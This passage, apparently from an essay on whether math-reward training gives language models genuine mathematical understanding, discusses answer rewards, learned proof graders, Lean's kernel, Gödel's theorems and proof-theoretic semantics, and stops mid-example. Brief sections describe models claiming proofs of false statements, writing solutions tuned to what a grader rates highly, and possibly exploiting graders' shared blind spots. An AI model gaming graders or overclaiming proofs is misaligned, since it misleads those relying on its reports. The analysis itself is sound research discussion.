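Scores have risen a great deal since. On the 2026 USAMO, *Beyond Benchmarks* gives GPT-5.5 98.2%, GPT-5.4 95.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47.0%. A jury of models assigned the grades, and people then reviewed them. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), written by the developers of a system for running models on long tasks, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave complete proofs for all six problems of the 2026 IMO. A second model audited the proofs, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

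So the low scores of 2025 did not reflect a permanent limit on language models. But we can't conclude from the scores that answer rewards eventually teach validity by themselves, because we can't tell from them which rewards produced the improvement. GPT-5.4's results are a reason for caution. It scored 95.2% on true statements, but when researchers gave it false ones, it claimed a proof about 62% of the time. It had evidently learned to write excellent proofs without learning to say "proved" only when it had one.

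### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Even a sound argument in the trace doesn't show that the model used it to reach its answer. Mang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models biased towards an answer made up plausible justifications that contradicted the facts. If the steps are written to fit the answer, they play no part in producing it, however good they look.

Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could get the answer without any steps. They had it write only a final answer, collected its 64 likeliest candidates, and checked whether the right one was among them. Depending on the benchmark, it was there for 33% to 73% of the problems. Luck can't explain this, because AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The right answer was among the candidates for 83% of the problems on which the model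 had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% for the other kinds of bad reasoning. Mang and colleagues think the likeliest source is memory, since the model may have seen the problem and its answer in its original training text. They note that this evidence is only a correlation.

This shows that there is often a second way to reach the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model uses it, because the model would still have to choose from a list of 64 candidates. For one problem whose answer is 809, the candidates also included 807, 808, 810, 1012 and 675. The written steps may be how the model picks 809, even when they would not satisfy a mathematician. But a miracle step, where the right value appears with nothing leading to it, looks much more like recall, which answer-only training rewards as much as calculation.

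Steps could also help a model answer correctly even if their words don't matter. A language model performs another round of computation for every word it writes, so a long trace gives it more computation before it answers. In the extreme case, a developer could train a model to write a row of dots, known as filler tokens, before its answer. If it then did better than a model that answered at once, the dots would have helped without stating anything. Any content would belong to the hidden states that the network computed while writing them.

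*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested something similar, using steps made of internal activity instead of words. Models that had these hidden steps but learned only from final answers did not do materially better than models trained to answer immediately. Models trained on written steps did much better than both. The pattern was the same with a small model on arithmetic, with a larger and more modern one, and on a set of logic puzzles.

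So giving a model extra room for computation doesn't reliably produce useful intermediate steps when it learns only from answers. This suggests that much of the usefulness of written steps comes from worked solutions by people, who write "340 + 68 = 408" when they are adding. The experiments with random rewards also pointed to the model's earlier training.

### What changes when a grader reads the steps

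The obvious remedy is to reward the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of rewarding steps and rewarding answers, using grade-school word problems. Feedback on final answers alone led to about as few wrong answers as feedback on steps, and needed less human labelling. But getting the steps right required feedback on steps or a learned model that imitated it. Their best system reduced the share of right answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from a previous best of 14.0%. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) showed that step-level supervision can improve mathematical reasoning. Lightman and colleagues also released PRM800K, a large set of step labels. R1 and its imitators then went back to rewarding answers,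 which are far easier to check.

Mang and colleagues returned to grading the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a small model learned to use these schemes to score whole solutions from 0 to 10. The researchers then trained a Qwen model on these scores and compared it with one trained on answers. Both made 1,024 attempts at each problem of the 2024 AIME. The model trained on schemes produced at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution for 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7% for the other. It made fewer miracle steps (50 against 175) but more harmless errors (118 against 67), which the researchers attributed to longer solutions having more places for mistakes. Gemini also judged the results, so the scheme-trained model may have learned to write solutions that Gemini rates highly as well as to reason better. In a check against human annotators,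 though, Gemini's judgements were mostly accurate and didn't favour that model.

Once a grader reads each step, the sceptic's third premise is false, because the reward no longer depends only on the answer. A model that strikes out the 6s in 16/64 can lose marks on its first attempt, without ever being given a fraction like 13/35, where the same method gives a wrong answer. But the choice between the fact reading and the checker reading then arises again for every line of the trace. "So this holds for all *n*" might be about all *n*, or about what the grader accepts.

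As with answer keys, it matters a lot whether the grader's mistakes are predictable, and learned graders have given reason for concern. When Petrov and colleagues had models grade the 2025 USAMO proofs, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 inflated the scores by up to 22 times, and o4-mini, which came closest to the experts, favoured solutions from its own developer's models. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to problems from the same contest and compared 20 models with two human graders. The humans gave the same mark 58% of the time and marks within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the models agreed with the human marks as well as the humans agreed with each other.

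The better AI graders of 2026 come closer to human-reviewed marks. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4's marks for three models were within a percentage point of the final human-reviewed ones, although the reviewers worked from marks that models had already given, which may have inflated the agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own proofs 85.7%, while their reviewed score was 74.4%.

Agreement among graders doesn't guarantee that they are right. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's entry for the 2026 IMO, which included a model trained with rewards from a model that graded its proofs. The official graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal threshold. Its own verifier and a separate jury of models had both put the score at about 32, and the whole difference came from two proofs that the officials gave one point each. Moshkov and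 colleagues call this a "shared blind spot". A model could learn to exploit such a predictable error, and comparing several learned graders wouldn't reveal it if they all made it.

Lean's kernel doesn't have blind spots of this kind, because it checks every inference against fixed rules. It won't accept a proof of the digit rule as a general statement, because 13/35 is a counterexample. Testing a few values of *n* won't prove a claim about all of them, and calling a step "trivial" has no effect. Here the reward is for validity, which rewarding final answers encourages only indirectly.

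A valid tactic can still lead nowhere, though, and only the finished proof shows that it was worth using. Kim and Yun found that rewarding tactics and finished proofs together worked better than rewarding either alone. Tactics are literally instructions, and the kernel checks the proof term they build. So a formal proof separates the instructions from the thing being checked, while a line like "340 + 68" may be both.

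The kernel also checks only the submitted proof. A model can simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s, then submit `(16 : ℚ) / 64 = 1 / 4`, where `ℚ` makes Lean use fractions. The standard tactic `norm_num` proves this by calculation, and the kernel accepts the proof however the model reached the answer. Without the `ℚ`, Lean would treat the numbers as whole numbers and round each division down. It would then accept even `13 / 35 = 1 / 5`, because both sides are 0.

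Informal reasoning written before a formal proof is therefore as unchecked as the working before a boxed answer. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that writes an informal solution and then a Lean proof of it. For the 2026 IMO, its developers added a final judge that compares the two and rejects a solution if the formal proof omits an argument from the informal one. They evidently thought that a formal proof that passed Lean's kernel was not enough to show that the informal reasoning was sound.

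## The gap between what a proof assistant can prove and what is true

Suppose that Lean's kernel has no bugs, every formal statement means what its author intended, and the model puts its whole argument into the proof it submits. When the kernel accepts the proof, we know that the statement follows from Lean's rules and axioms. This shows that the statement is true only if everything that follows from them is true, and the kernel doesn't check that.

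Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The official documentation for Lean describes three of them as important to how people do mathematics in it:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets us group related objects and treat each group as one thing, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` supplies an object of any type that has at least one, without a method for finding it.

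Lean's three standard axioms together let it prove "*P* or not *P*" for every statement *P*. The proof of `17 * 24 = 408` uses none of them.

Far longer proofs have the same basis. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with help from the company's model Claude. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines long, and the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, ran several independent checkers and certified it within a day. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. The Clay Mathematics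 Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### How much Lean assumes

Mathematicians usually measure the strength of a system against ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, from which nearly all ordinary mathematics follows. Lean assumes more than ZFC. In his 2019 thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, Mario Carneiro compared Lean with ZFC plus the axioms that there is at least one inaccessible cardinal, at least two, and so on for every finite number. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual ways of building bigger ones. Carneiro proved that Lean is consistent, meaning that it doesn't prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1, exactly when this stronger set theory is.

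That result alone isn't enough reason to trust Lean's theorems. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino imagine a mathematician who receives a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The mathematician believes the strengthened set theory, so they accept that Lean is consistent. But two consistent systems can still prove different things. Bresolin and Mamino show that Lean and the strengthened set theory prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, under the usual translation between them. The mathematician can then accept the twin prime conjecture, because their own axioms prove it too.

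Someone who trusts Lean's axioms can conclude from a Lean proof that a statement is true, while someone who doubts them can conclude only that Lean proves it. Even if we trust the axioms, Gödel's theorems show that some true statements can't be proved from them.

### Gödel's two theorems

Kurt Gödel published his two incompleteness theorems in 1931. They apply to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. Such a system is sound if every statement about numbers that it proves is true. The first theorem implies that a sound system leaves some statement about numbers independent, meaning that the system can neither prove nor refute it. According to the second theorem, a consistent system can't prove its own consistency.

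The independent statement comes from a trick with code numbers:

1. Give every formula and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation, and "*p* is the code of a proof of the formula with code *s*" becomes a statement of arithmetic.
2. Write a formula *D*(*x*) for the following condition: no number is the code of a proof of the sentence we get by putting the number *x* into the formula with code *x*.
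3. *D* has a code number too. Call it *d*, and put *d* into *D*. The result, *D*(*d*), is Gödel's sentence *G*.

*G* is about the sentence we get by putting *d* into the formula with code *d*. That formula is *D*, so the sentence is *G* itself. So *G* is true exactly when it has no proof.

Suppose the system is sound, so it never proves a falsehood. If it proved *G*, then *G* would have a proof and would therefore be false. So *G* has no proof, which makes it true. "Not *G*" is then false, so the system can't prove that either.

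The second theorem follows by turning part of this argument into a formal proof. Consistency alone is enough to show that *G* has no proof, and the system can itself prove that if it is consistent, then *G* has no proof. If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could conclude that *G* has no proof, which is equivalent to *G* and so can't be proved if the system is consistent.

A consistent system can prove falsehoods. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so we can add the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" without creating a contradiction. Bresolin and Mamino use this example to explain why a proof in a merely consistent system needn't convince anyone.

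For some statements, though, consistency is enough. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it were false, a system could prove that some even number is a counterexample by trying every pair of smaller primes. A system that also proved the conjecture would contradict itself, so a consistent system can't prove the conjecture if it is false. The Riemann hypothesis has an equivalent of the same form, so anyone who believes that Lean is consistent has enough reason to accept what the kernel accepted in November 2026. The twin prime conjecture is different, because no calculation could show that twin primes run out. To accept a proof of it, we have to believe that Lean's theorems about numbers are true as well as consistent with one another.

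Mint reports that two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Someone working within Lean could prove that a checker follows Lean's rules. But if Lean is consistent, they couldn't prove that its rules are consistent, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A proof of both would have to assume something that Lean can't prove.

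### What proof rewards can't reach

Suppose a developer adds Lean's Gödel sentence, *G*, to a training set and rewards the model for proving or refuting it, as Google DeepMind did with the statements it gave AlphaProof. If Lean is sound, its kernel will never accept a proof of *G* or of its negation. Every attempt earns 0, and because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between attempts, training doesn't push the model towards *G* or away from it. The model can earn a reward for proving "*G* or not *G*", which Lean accepts at once, but not for saying which of the two is true.

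The earlier examples in which the fact reading and the checker reading differ all involved some fault, such as a misprint in the key. Here the kernel works perfectly, yet a state that represents *G* as holding is true on the fact reading and false on the checker reading, whatever proof the model submits.

The developer could add the axiom that Lean is consistent. *G* would then be provable, but the enlarged system would have a Gödel sentence of its own. The developer could also add the opposite axiom, that Lean is inconsistent, without creating a contradiction (assuming that Lean is consistent). A kernel using that axiom would run just as smoothly, but a model trained on it would be rewarded for proving some false statements. Only the first axiom is true, and no verdict from either kernel would show a model trained on it whether its kernel had the true one.

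An answer key doesn't have the same limit. Whoever writes it could go through the argument above, conclude that *G* is true if Lean is sound, and list "true" as the answer. The reward would then depend on that person's trust in Lean.

### A number that set theory can't determine

There are more concrete examples than Gödel's sentence, which looks contrived. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer with a fixed number of internal states. It moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a table of rules. Some machines eventually halt when started on a tape of zeros, and others run forever. The Busy Beaver number *S*(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any halting machine with *n* states and two symbols takes when started on that tape.

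No program can compute *S*(*n*) for every *n*. An *n*-state machine that runs for more than *S*(*n*) steps will never halt, so such a program would let us work out whether any given machine halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible. But people can find particular values. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration proved in 2024 that *S*(5) = 47,176,870, using the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq). The proof settles whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. General methods dealt with all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps.

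With more states, the problem includes famous open questions. A 25-state machine can test even numbers one by one and halt if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, so finding *S*(25) requires settling the conjecture. A machine can also go through every proof in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and halt if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, this machine runs forever, and by Gödel's second theorem ZF can't prove that it does.

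The smallest known machine of this kind has 215 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. The record was 748 states in 2016 and 432 in August 2025, then fell four times between 11 and 21 October 2026. People formally verified the last three record-setting machines in Rocq with the help of AI models.

ZF therefore can't determine *S*(215). If it proved that *S*(215) is some number *k*, we could run the machine for *k* steps, see that it hadn't halted, and conclude within ZF that it never would. That would prove ZF consistent. Adding the axiom of choice doesn't help, because ZF and ZFC prove that exactly the same machines run forever.

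The smallest *n* for which ZF can't determine *S*(*n*) is known only to lie between 6 and 215. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that it is at most 20. It is hard to tell an unprovable case from one that people haven't solved yet. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) reports that in October 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge used a Gemini-based system to find rules that describe the behaviour of 11 six-state machines, and verified the rules in Lean. Whether those machines halt is still unknown.

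Lean is stronger than ZF and proves ZF consistent, so it can prove that the 215-state machine runs forever, and 215 isn't quite the right number for a model trained with Lean. This proof doesn't give us *S*(215), which also depends on every other 215-state machine. But a 493-state machine, built in February 2026, searches for a contradiction in a set theory with infinities far larger than inaccessible cardinals. If that theory is consistent, neither it nor Lean can prove that the machine runs forever, so Lean can't determine *S*(493).

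### The argument from many models

So far we have assumed that Lean's theorems are about the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and that Lean can't prove every truth about them. A more radical argument is that the proofs Lean accepts don't determine which numbers the theorems are about.

Logicians call any structure in which a set of axioms holds a "model" of the axioms, but we will say "structure" to avoid confusion with AI models. Gödel's earlier completeness theorem implies that if a consistent system can't refute a sentence, the axioms and the sentence both hold in some structure. Lean can't refute "Lean is inconsistent", since doing so would prove Lean's consistency. So Lean's axioms and "Lean is inconsistent" both hold in some structure.

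In this structure, some object counts as the code number of a proof of 0 = 1. It can't be 0, 1, 2 or any other number we could reach by counting, because Lean can prove for each of those that it isn't the code of such a proof. The object must therefore come after all of them. The structure contains the ordinary numbers followed by extra ones, called nonstandard numbers, which still have successors and obey every law of arithmetic that Lean can prove. The "proof" of 0 = 1 has a nonstandard length, so nobody could write it down.

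The argument then goes like this:

1. Every statement that the kernel accepts holds in every structure that satisfies Lean's axioms.
2. Some of these structures contain only ordinary numbers, while others contain nonstandard numbers too, and they disagree about whether Lean is consistent.
3. So accepted proofs don't favour one kind of structure over the other.
4. If accepted proofs are all that gives a state its content, then a state about "all numbers" could be about either kind, and the belief that Lean is consistent has no definite truth value.

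This resembles the puzzle about plus and quus, except that testing more sums wouldn't help, because these structures agree on every sum of ordinary numbers. The equation "17 × 24 = 408" holds in every structure, so the argument doesn't cast doubt on its truth. It does cast doubt on general claims that Lean can't settle, such as the claim that a certain machine never halts.

We can't dismiss a structure with extra numbers as the wrong one just by comparing it with `Nat`, Lean's own type of natural numbers, because the argument was about what fixes the meaning of `Nat`. Bresolin and Mamino point out that Lean can construct a structure that satisfies ZFC and in which "ZFC is inconsistent" holds, even though Lean proves the opposite about `Nat`. So within Lean we can see that the structure's numbers aren't the real ones, but only by comparison with `Nat`.

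### What could single out the ordinary numbers

The oldest reply appeals to the full principle of induction, that any collection of numbers contains every number if it contains 0 and the successor of each of its members. In a structure with nonstandard numbers, the collection of ordinary numbers meets both conditions but leaves out the nonstandard ones, so the structure breaks the principle. Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that axioms with this kind of induction, now called second-order axioms, describe only one structure, apart from differences in what we call its members.

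Lean's induction rule covers every collection that can be expressed in Lean, and Dedekind's theorem can be proved there. But like everything else proved in Lean, the theorem also holds in the nonstandard structures. In those structures, "every collection" covers only the collections the structure contains, and the collection of ordinary numbers isn't one of them. The reply works only if something other than the proofs makes "every collection" mean every collection whatsoever.

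Vann McGee's *How We Learn Mathematical Language* (1997) proposes something that could rule out nonstandard numbers. When we learn induction, we are prepared to apply it to any new word we come to understand, as well as to the words we already have. If we learned a word that was true of exactly the ordinary numbers, induction would let us prove that every number is ordinary. We would then reject nonstandard numbers rather than give up induction.

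Charles Parsons gave a related argument that can be applied to AI. Suppose that a mathematician and a language model each use induction and each let it cover the other's vocabulary. They can pair the mathematician's 0 with the model's 0, then pair the successors of any numbers already paired, and prove by induction that no number on either side is left over. They therefore mean numbers with the same structure, but this leaves open whether those are the ordinary numbers. Hartry Field similarly objected to McGee that a new word excludes nonstandard numbers only if it has a definite meaning that separates them from the ordinary ones, and the sceptic doubts that any word does.

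Field looked to the physical world instead for a definite meaning of "finite". Suppose that time goes on forever, and that only finitely many seconds pass between any two moments. Then a collection is finite exactly when we could match its members one by one with the seconds between some two moments. Our words for time get their meaning from our contact with the world, so the physical facts could give "finite" a definite meaning too. The ordinary numbers are then those with finitely many numbers below them.

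One drawback of the reply is that it depends on cosmology. If time ends, the matching runs out, and it would be strange for arithmetic to become indefinite as a result. The reply also needs a speaker whose words or states are already about time. A language model's words or states might be about time because of the text it learned from, but proof rewards alone do not make them so.

Jared Warren, in *Shadows of Syntax* (2020), relies on a rule of inference with infinitely many premises, usually called the ω-rule:

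from *A*(0), *A*(1), *A*(2), …, infer that *A*(*n*) holds for every *n*.

With this rule we can prove Gödel's sentence *G*, because we can check for each number that it isn't the code of a proof of *G*. Adding the rule to the usual axioms of arithmetic makes every true statement of arithmetic provable. The usual objection is that nobody can go through infinitely many premises. Warren replies that a person can accept them all by being disposed to accept each one, and can then draw the conclusion in a single step.

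If people can reason this way, the rule gives them more than any proof assistant does. Lean's kernel checks finite proofs, so it rejects a general claim supported only by its instances, even if every instance is true. A model that followed the ω-rule must have learned it from something other than the kernel. The sceptic can also ask whether "each one" covers only the ordinary numbers, and the answer depends on the person's dispositions, as it did with quus.

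The most persuasive reply is that a machine either halts after finitely many steps or never halts, and it is very hard to believe that there could be no fact about which. If there always is one, then "Lean is consistent" has a definite truth value, because it is true exactly when a machine searching for a contradiction in Lean never halts. Since a number of steps is a natural number, anyone with a definite idea of a finite number of steps also has a definite idea of the natural numbers, which gives every statement of arithmetic a definite truth value.

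The sceptic will answer that "a finite number of steps" is as open to reinterpretation as "number". In some of the structures, a machine that searches for a contradiction in Lean halts after a nonstandard number of steps. But this answer undermines the sceptic's argument, which is about accepted proofs, and a proof is a finite string of symbols. If "finite" has no definite meaning, neither does "provable in Lean", and the sceptic can't keep provability fixed while letting the numbers vary.

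The same point applies to the checker reading. Whether the kernel accepts a particular output is settled by an event in a particular computer, but whether a statement has any proof the kernel would accept is a question about all finite strings. That makes it as much a question of arithmetic as whether Gödel's sentence is true. Someone who gives up on mathematical facts because they seem indefinite therefore can't fall back on facts about what is provable.

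This is good reason to think that arithmetic is definite and that the conclusion of the argument from many models is false. Its first three steps are sound, so the mistake must be the fourth step's assumption that only accepted proofs give a state its content. An AI model's procedures could also supply some of that content. For example, the instruction to keep adding columns until none are left involves the idea of a process that ends. As with quus, whether the model has such a procedure depends on what its network does when it adds, which the kernel doesn't check.

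### The continuum hypothesis

The case for definite truth values is weaker outside arithmetic. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers, which include all the infinite decimals, than whole numbers, though both are infinite. The continuum hypothesis is that no infinite size lies between the two. Gödel showed that ZFC can't refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC can't prove it. Carneiro notes in an online discussion (Carneiro and Paz, 2024) that Lean with its three standard axioms can't prove or refute it either. Böving and Rute (2023) sketch the reason. We can build Lean's types out of sets in any structure that satisfies set theory with enough large infinities, and the hypothesis holds in some of these structures but not in others.

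The continuum hypothesis differs from Lean's Gödel sentence in two ways. Anyone who trusts Lean has a reason to accept its Gödel sentence, which is true if Lean is sound, but that trust gives no reason to accept or reject the continuum hypothesis. The hypothesis also makes no difference to arithmetic. If we can prove a statement about whole numbers from ZFC together with either the hypothesis or its negation, we can prove it from ZFC alone. So the hypothesis never affects whether a program halts or how many tiles a floor needs.

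This affects how much the replies can achieve:

| What fixes the meaning | Would it settle arithmetic? | Would it settle the continuum hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|
| Induction over every collection whatever | Yes | Yes, if "every collection" is also definite for real numbers |
| Induction open to new words | Yes | Only with further assumptions about sets |
| Facts about time | Yes | No |
| The ω-rule | Yes | No |
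| Definite facts about which machines halt after finitely many steps | Yes | No |

The last three replies give a definite meaning to "finite", but the continuum hypothesis is about infinite collections of real numbers. McGee argued that his approach extends to sets if our axioms for them still hold when we add new words to our language, and if our talk of "everything" really covers everything. But the sceptic can doubt our talk of "everything" as easily as our talk of every collection. So one can coherently hold, as Field does, that arithmetic is definite while some questions in set theory have no definite answer.

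A model can still earn rewards in this area, for example by proving in Lean that ZFC doesn't settle the continuum hypothesis, as Jesse Han and Floris van Doorn did in a 2020 paper. But suppose one developer adds the hypothesis to Lean as an axiom and another adds its negation. If Lean is sound, neither kernel would ever accept a false statement about whole numbers, whereas a kernel with the axiom that Lean is inconsistent would. Models trained on the two kernels would earn rewards for opposite conclusions about the continuum hypothesis. Neither model would be wrong unless "every collection" has a definite meaning that the rewards don't supply.

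## Theories on which proofs give mathematical statements their meaning

What Lean can prove can differ from what is true only if being true is different from having a proof. Some logicians and philosophers would remove that difference by taking the meaning of a mathematical statement to be what counts as a proof of it. On their view, to understand "there is no largest prime" is to know what would prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof-Theoretic Semantics* presents this as an alternative to explaining meaning through truth conditions.

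The view would help with two of the difficulties for success semantics. First, the product of 17 and 24 can't cause a reward, but a written proof can, because a program reads it. Second, "17 × 24 = 408" and "there is no largest prime" are true in the same possible worlds, but the view gives them different meanings because a proof of one isn't a proof of the other.

### From Gentzen to Martin-Löf

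Gerhard Gentzen started this line of thought in 1934 with a system of logic that has two kinds of rules for each logical word. We use introduction rules to prove statements containing the word, and elimination rules to draw conclusions from those statements. For "and", the introduction rule takes us from a proof of A and a proof of B to "A and B". The elimination rules take us from "A and B" to A and to B. Gentzen remarked that the introduction rules are in effect definitions of the logical words, and the elimination rules are only consequences of these definitions.

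Michael Dummett argued that mathematical statements must get their meaning from proofs, because speakers must be able to show through their use of a sentence that they understand it. A mathematician can show that they would recognise a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. But nobody can check infinitely many even numbers, so it is unclear how anyone could show that they grasp what it would mean for the conjecture to be true without a proof. In *Truth Conditions and Criteria* (Scruton and Wright, 1976), Roger Scruton replies that the distinction between truth and evidence is too fundamental to give up outside mathematics, but he leaves open how well Dummett's view works for mathematics.

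Dag Prawitz added a definition of a valid proof that doesn't depend on a list of permitted rules. A direct proof ends with an introduction rule and is valid if its parts are valid. An indirect proof is valid if we have a procedure for converting it into a valid direct one.

Per Martin-Löf turned proofs into objects that belong to the same formal language as numbers and functions. In his theory, we explain what a proposition means by specifying which objects count as proofs of it. Checking a proof then means checking its type, which is how Lean's kernel works.

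### Proofs as objects

This correspondence between propositions and types is named after Haskell Curry and William Howard. The following table lists the objects that count as proofs on the constructive version of the idea.

| Statement | What counts as a proof |
|---|---|
| A and B | A proof of A paired with a proof of B |
| A or B | A proof of A or a proof of B, labelled to show which it is |
| If A, then B | A function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
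| Some *n* has property P | A particular number, paired with a proof that it has P |
| Every *n* has property P | A function that takes each number to a proof that it has P |

Here is a proof in Lean that some number multiplied by itself gives 49:

```
theorem root_of_49 : ∃ n : Nat, n * n = 49 :=
  ⟨7, rfl⟩
```

The angle brackets form a pair. Its first part is the number 7, and its second part, `rfl`, has to be a proof that `7 * 7 = 49`. The kernel computes 7 × 7, gets 49 and accepts. If we replace the 7 with 6, it computes 36 and rejects the pair. Anyone who has the proof can read off a number that works.

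An indirect proof may not show its number as openly, but in constructive logic we can always convert it into one that does. Dummett called a general version of this the "fundamental assumption", which is that if a logically complex statement has a proof, it has one that ends with an introduction rule. Similarly, according to Lean's documentation, any complete expression for a natural number in Lean without extra axioms computes to a numeral.

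Lean's classical axioms break this rule. The following theorem is about an arbitrary statement *G*, and we can take *G* to be Goldbach's conjecture:

```
theorem answer_exists (G : Prop) :
    ∃ n : Nat, (n = 1 ∧ G) ∨ (n = 0 ∧ ¬G) := by
  cases Classical.em G with
  | inl h => exact ⟨1, Or.inl ⟨rfl, h⟩⟩
  | inr h => exact ⟨0, Or.inr ⟨rfl, h⟩⟩
```

In words, there is a number that is 1 if *G* is true and 0 if it is false. The proof considers both cases and gives a number for each. `Classical.em`, the law of excluded middle, supplies "*G* or not *G*" without a proof of either, so the kernel accepts the theorem although nobody can read the number off the proof. Anyone who could would know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. If *G* is instead Lean's own Gödel sentence, then (assuming Lean is sound) Lean has no direct proof of this theorem, because a direct proof would have to include a proof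 or a refutation of *G*.

Lean derives excluded middle from its axiom of choice, which, according to its documentation, "magically produces" an object from the mere statement that one exists. Users must mark a definition as `noncomputable` if it relies on choice to produce data. Proofs are exempt, as *Can you prove that a proof doesn't use a specific axiom?* (2026) explains, so `answer_exists` carries no such mark. Its reliance on choice shows up only if we ask Lean to list the axioms the proof uses.

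A developer could reject every proof with choice on that list, but this would exclude some proofs about numbers that are easy to compute. Lean's reference manual includes an elementary proof about rounding a number up to an odd one, for example, and the tactics that built it brought in all three standard axioms, including choice.

Another way to restore the link between meaning and proof is to reinterpret what classical proofs establish. In 1929 Valery Glivenko showed that a statement of propositional logic has a classical proof exactly when its double negation has a constructive one, and Gödel and Gentzen later extended the idea to "some" and "every". A classical proof that some number has a property then becomes a constructive proof that not every number lacks it. This gives classical proofs a constructive meaning, but a weaker one than their statements seem to have. It also covers only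 logic, not further assumptions such as the axiom of choice.

### An argument for mathematical meaning in a model

If proofs give statements their meaning, there is a short argument that a model trained on Lean's verdicts has states about mathematics:

1. What counts as a proof of a mathematical statement gives the statement its meaning.
2. Lean's kernel enforces these conditions, because it accepts an output only if it is a proof of the statement.
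3. Training on the kernel's verdicts selects states in the model for producing outputs that meet the conditions.
4. A state selected in this way has the meaning of the statement as its content.
5. So the model has states with mathematical content.

The argument doesn't cover a model trained like R1-Zero, since an answer key accepts "408" without any proof. It also doesn't remove every difference between the fact reading and the checker reading. A kernel with a bug could accept something that isn't a proof, and one that ran out of time could fail to accept a valid proof. But the argument would remove the difference that remains when the kernel works perfectly, because every mathematical truth would be provable under the kernel's rules.

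The second premise needs qualifying because of the classical axioms. The kernel enforces Lean's proof conditions, which differ from the constructive ones in the table, so a defender has to say that Lean's conditions, rather than the constructive ones, give Lean's statements their meaning. The third premise is also partly empirical. In the experiments with format rewards and random rewards, much of the improvement seems to have come from abilities the models already had. If the same is true of proof training, text rather than the kernel did much of the selecting.

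The fourth premise seems the most doubtful, because the rules arguably belong to the kernel and not to the model. To prove `17 * 24 = 408`, a model only has to write `rfl`, and the kernel does the multiplication. A model could also try proofs until the kernel accepts one, without knowing anything about the rules.

How serious this is depends on what makes a rule one's own. In *Inferentialism*, a survey of theories that explain meaning through inference, Murzi and Steinberger (2015) separate the claim that inferences determine an expression's meaning from the claim that understanding the expression is knowing its role in inference. They also describe several versions of the first claim. It may concern the inferences speakers are disposed to make or the ones they ought to make, and it may apply to one speaker or to a whole community.

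On the community version, the symbols in a model's proof get their meaning from how people use Lean, just as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original page. This doesn't show that anything inside the model has content.

We can instead look at the model's own dispositions and test whether it follows the rules when no kernel is running. Researchers could give it proofs that each contain one illegal step and ask it to find the step, or give it "A and B" as an assumption in a new setting and see what it infers. A system that succeeds only by submitting thousands of candidates could do badly on these tests, since the kernel filters out its mistakes. There is much stronger evidence that a model follows the rules if it usually writes a long correct proof on its first attempt, because text produced without regard to the rules would almost never pass the kernel's check.

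The version based on what speakers ought to infer also requires a speaker to recognise, in some sense, that the inferences are correct, as a person does when they withdraw a conclusion after finding a bad step. A model might learn to do this, but it can be rewarded for a finished proof without doing so.

A person can understand the claim that the fifth Busy Beaver value is 47,176,870 without going through all 181,385,789 machines in the formal proof. On the proof-based view, they need only know what would count as a proof, and they can leave the checking to a kernel. The standard for understanding shouldn't be so high that people fail it too, so the model's use of a kernel isn't by itself a reason to deny that it understands anything.

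### Rules that prove too much

If rules could give a word its meaning just because somebody laid them down, we could invent a word with any rules we liked. Arthur Prior made this objection in 1960 with the word "tonk". From A, we may infer "A tonk B", as with "or". From "A tonk B", we may infer B, as with "and". We can add these rules to Lean as axioms:

```
axiom Tonk : Prop → Prop → Prop
axiom Tonk.intro {A B : Prop} : A → Tonk A B
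axiom Tonk.elim {A B : Prop} : Tonk A B → B

theorem oops : 17 * 24 = 406 :=
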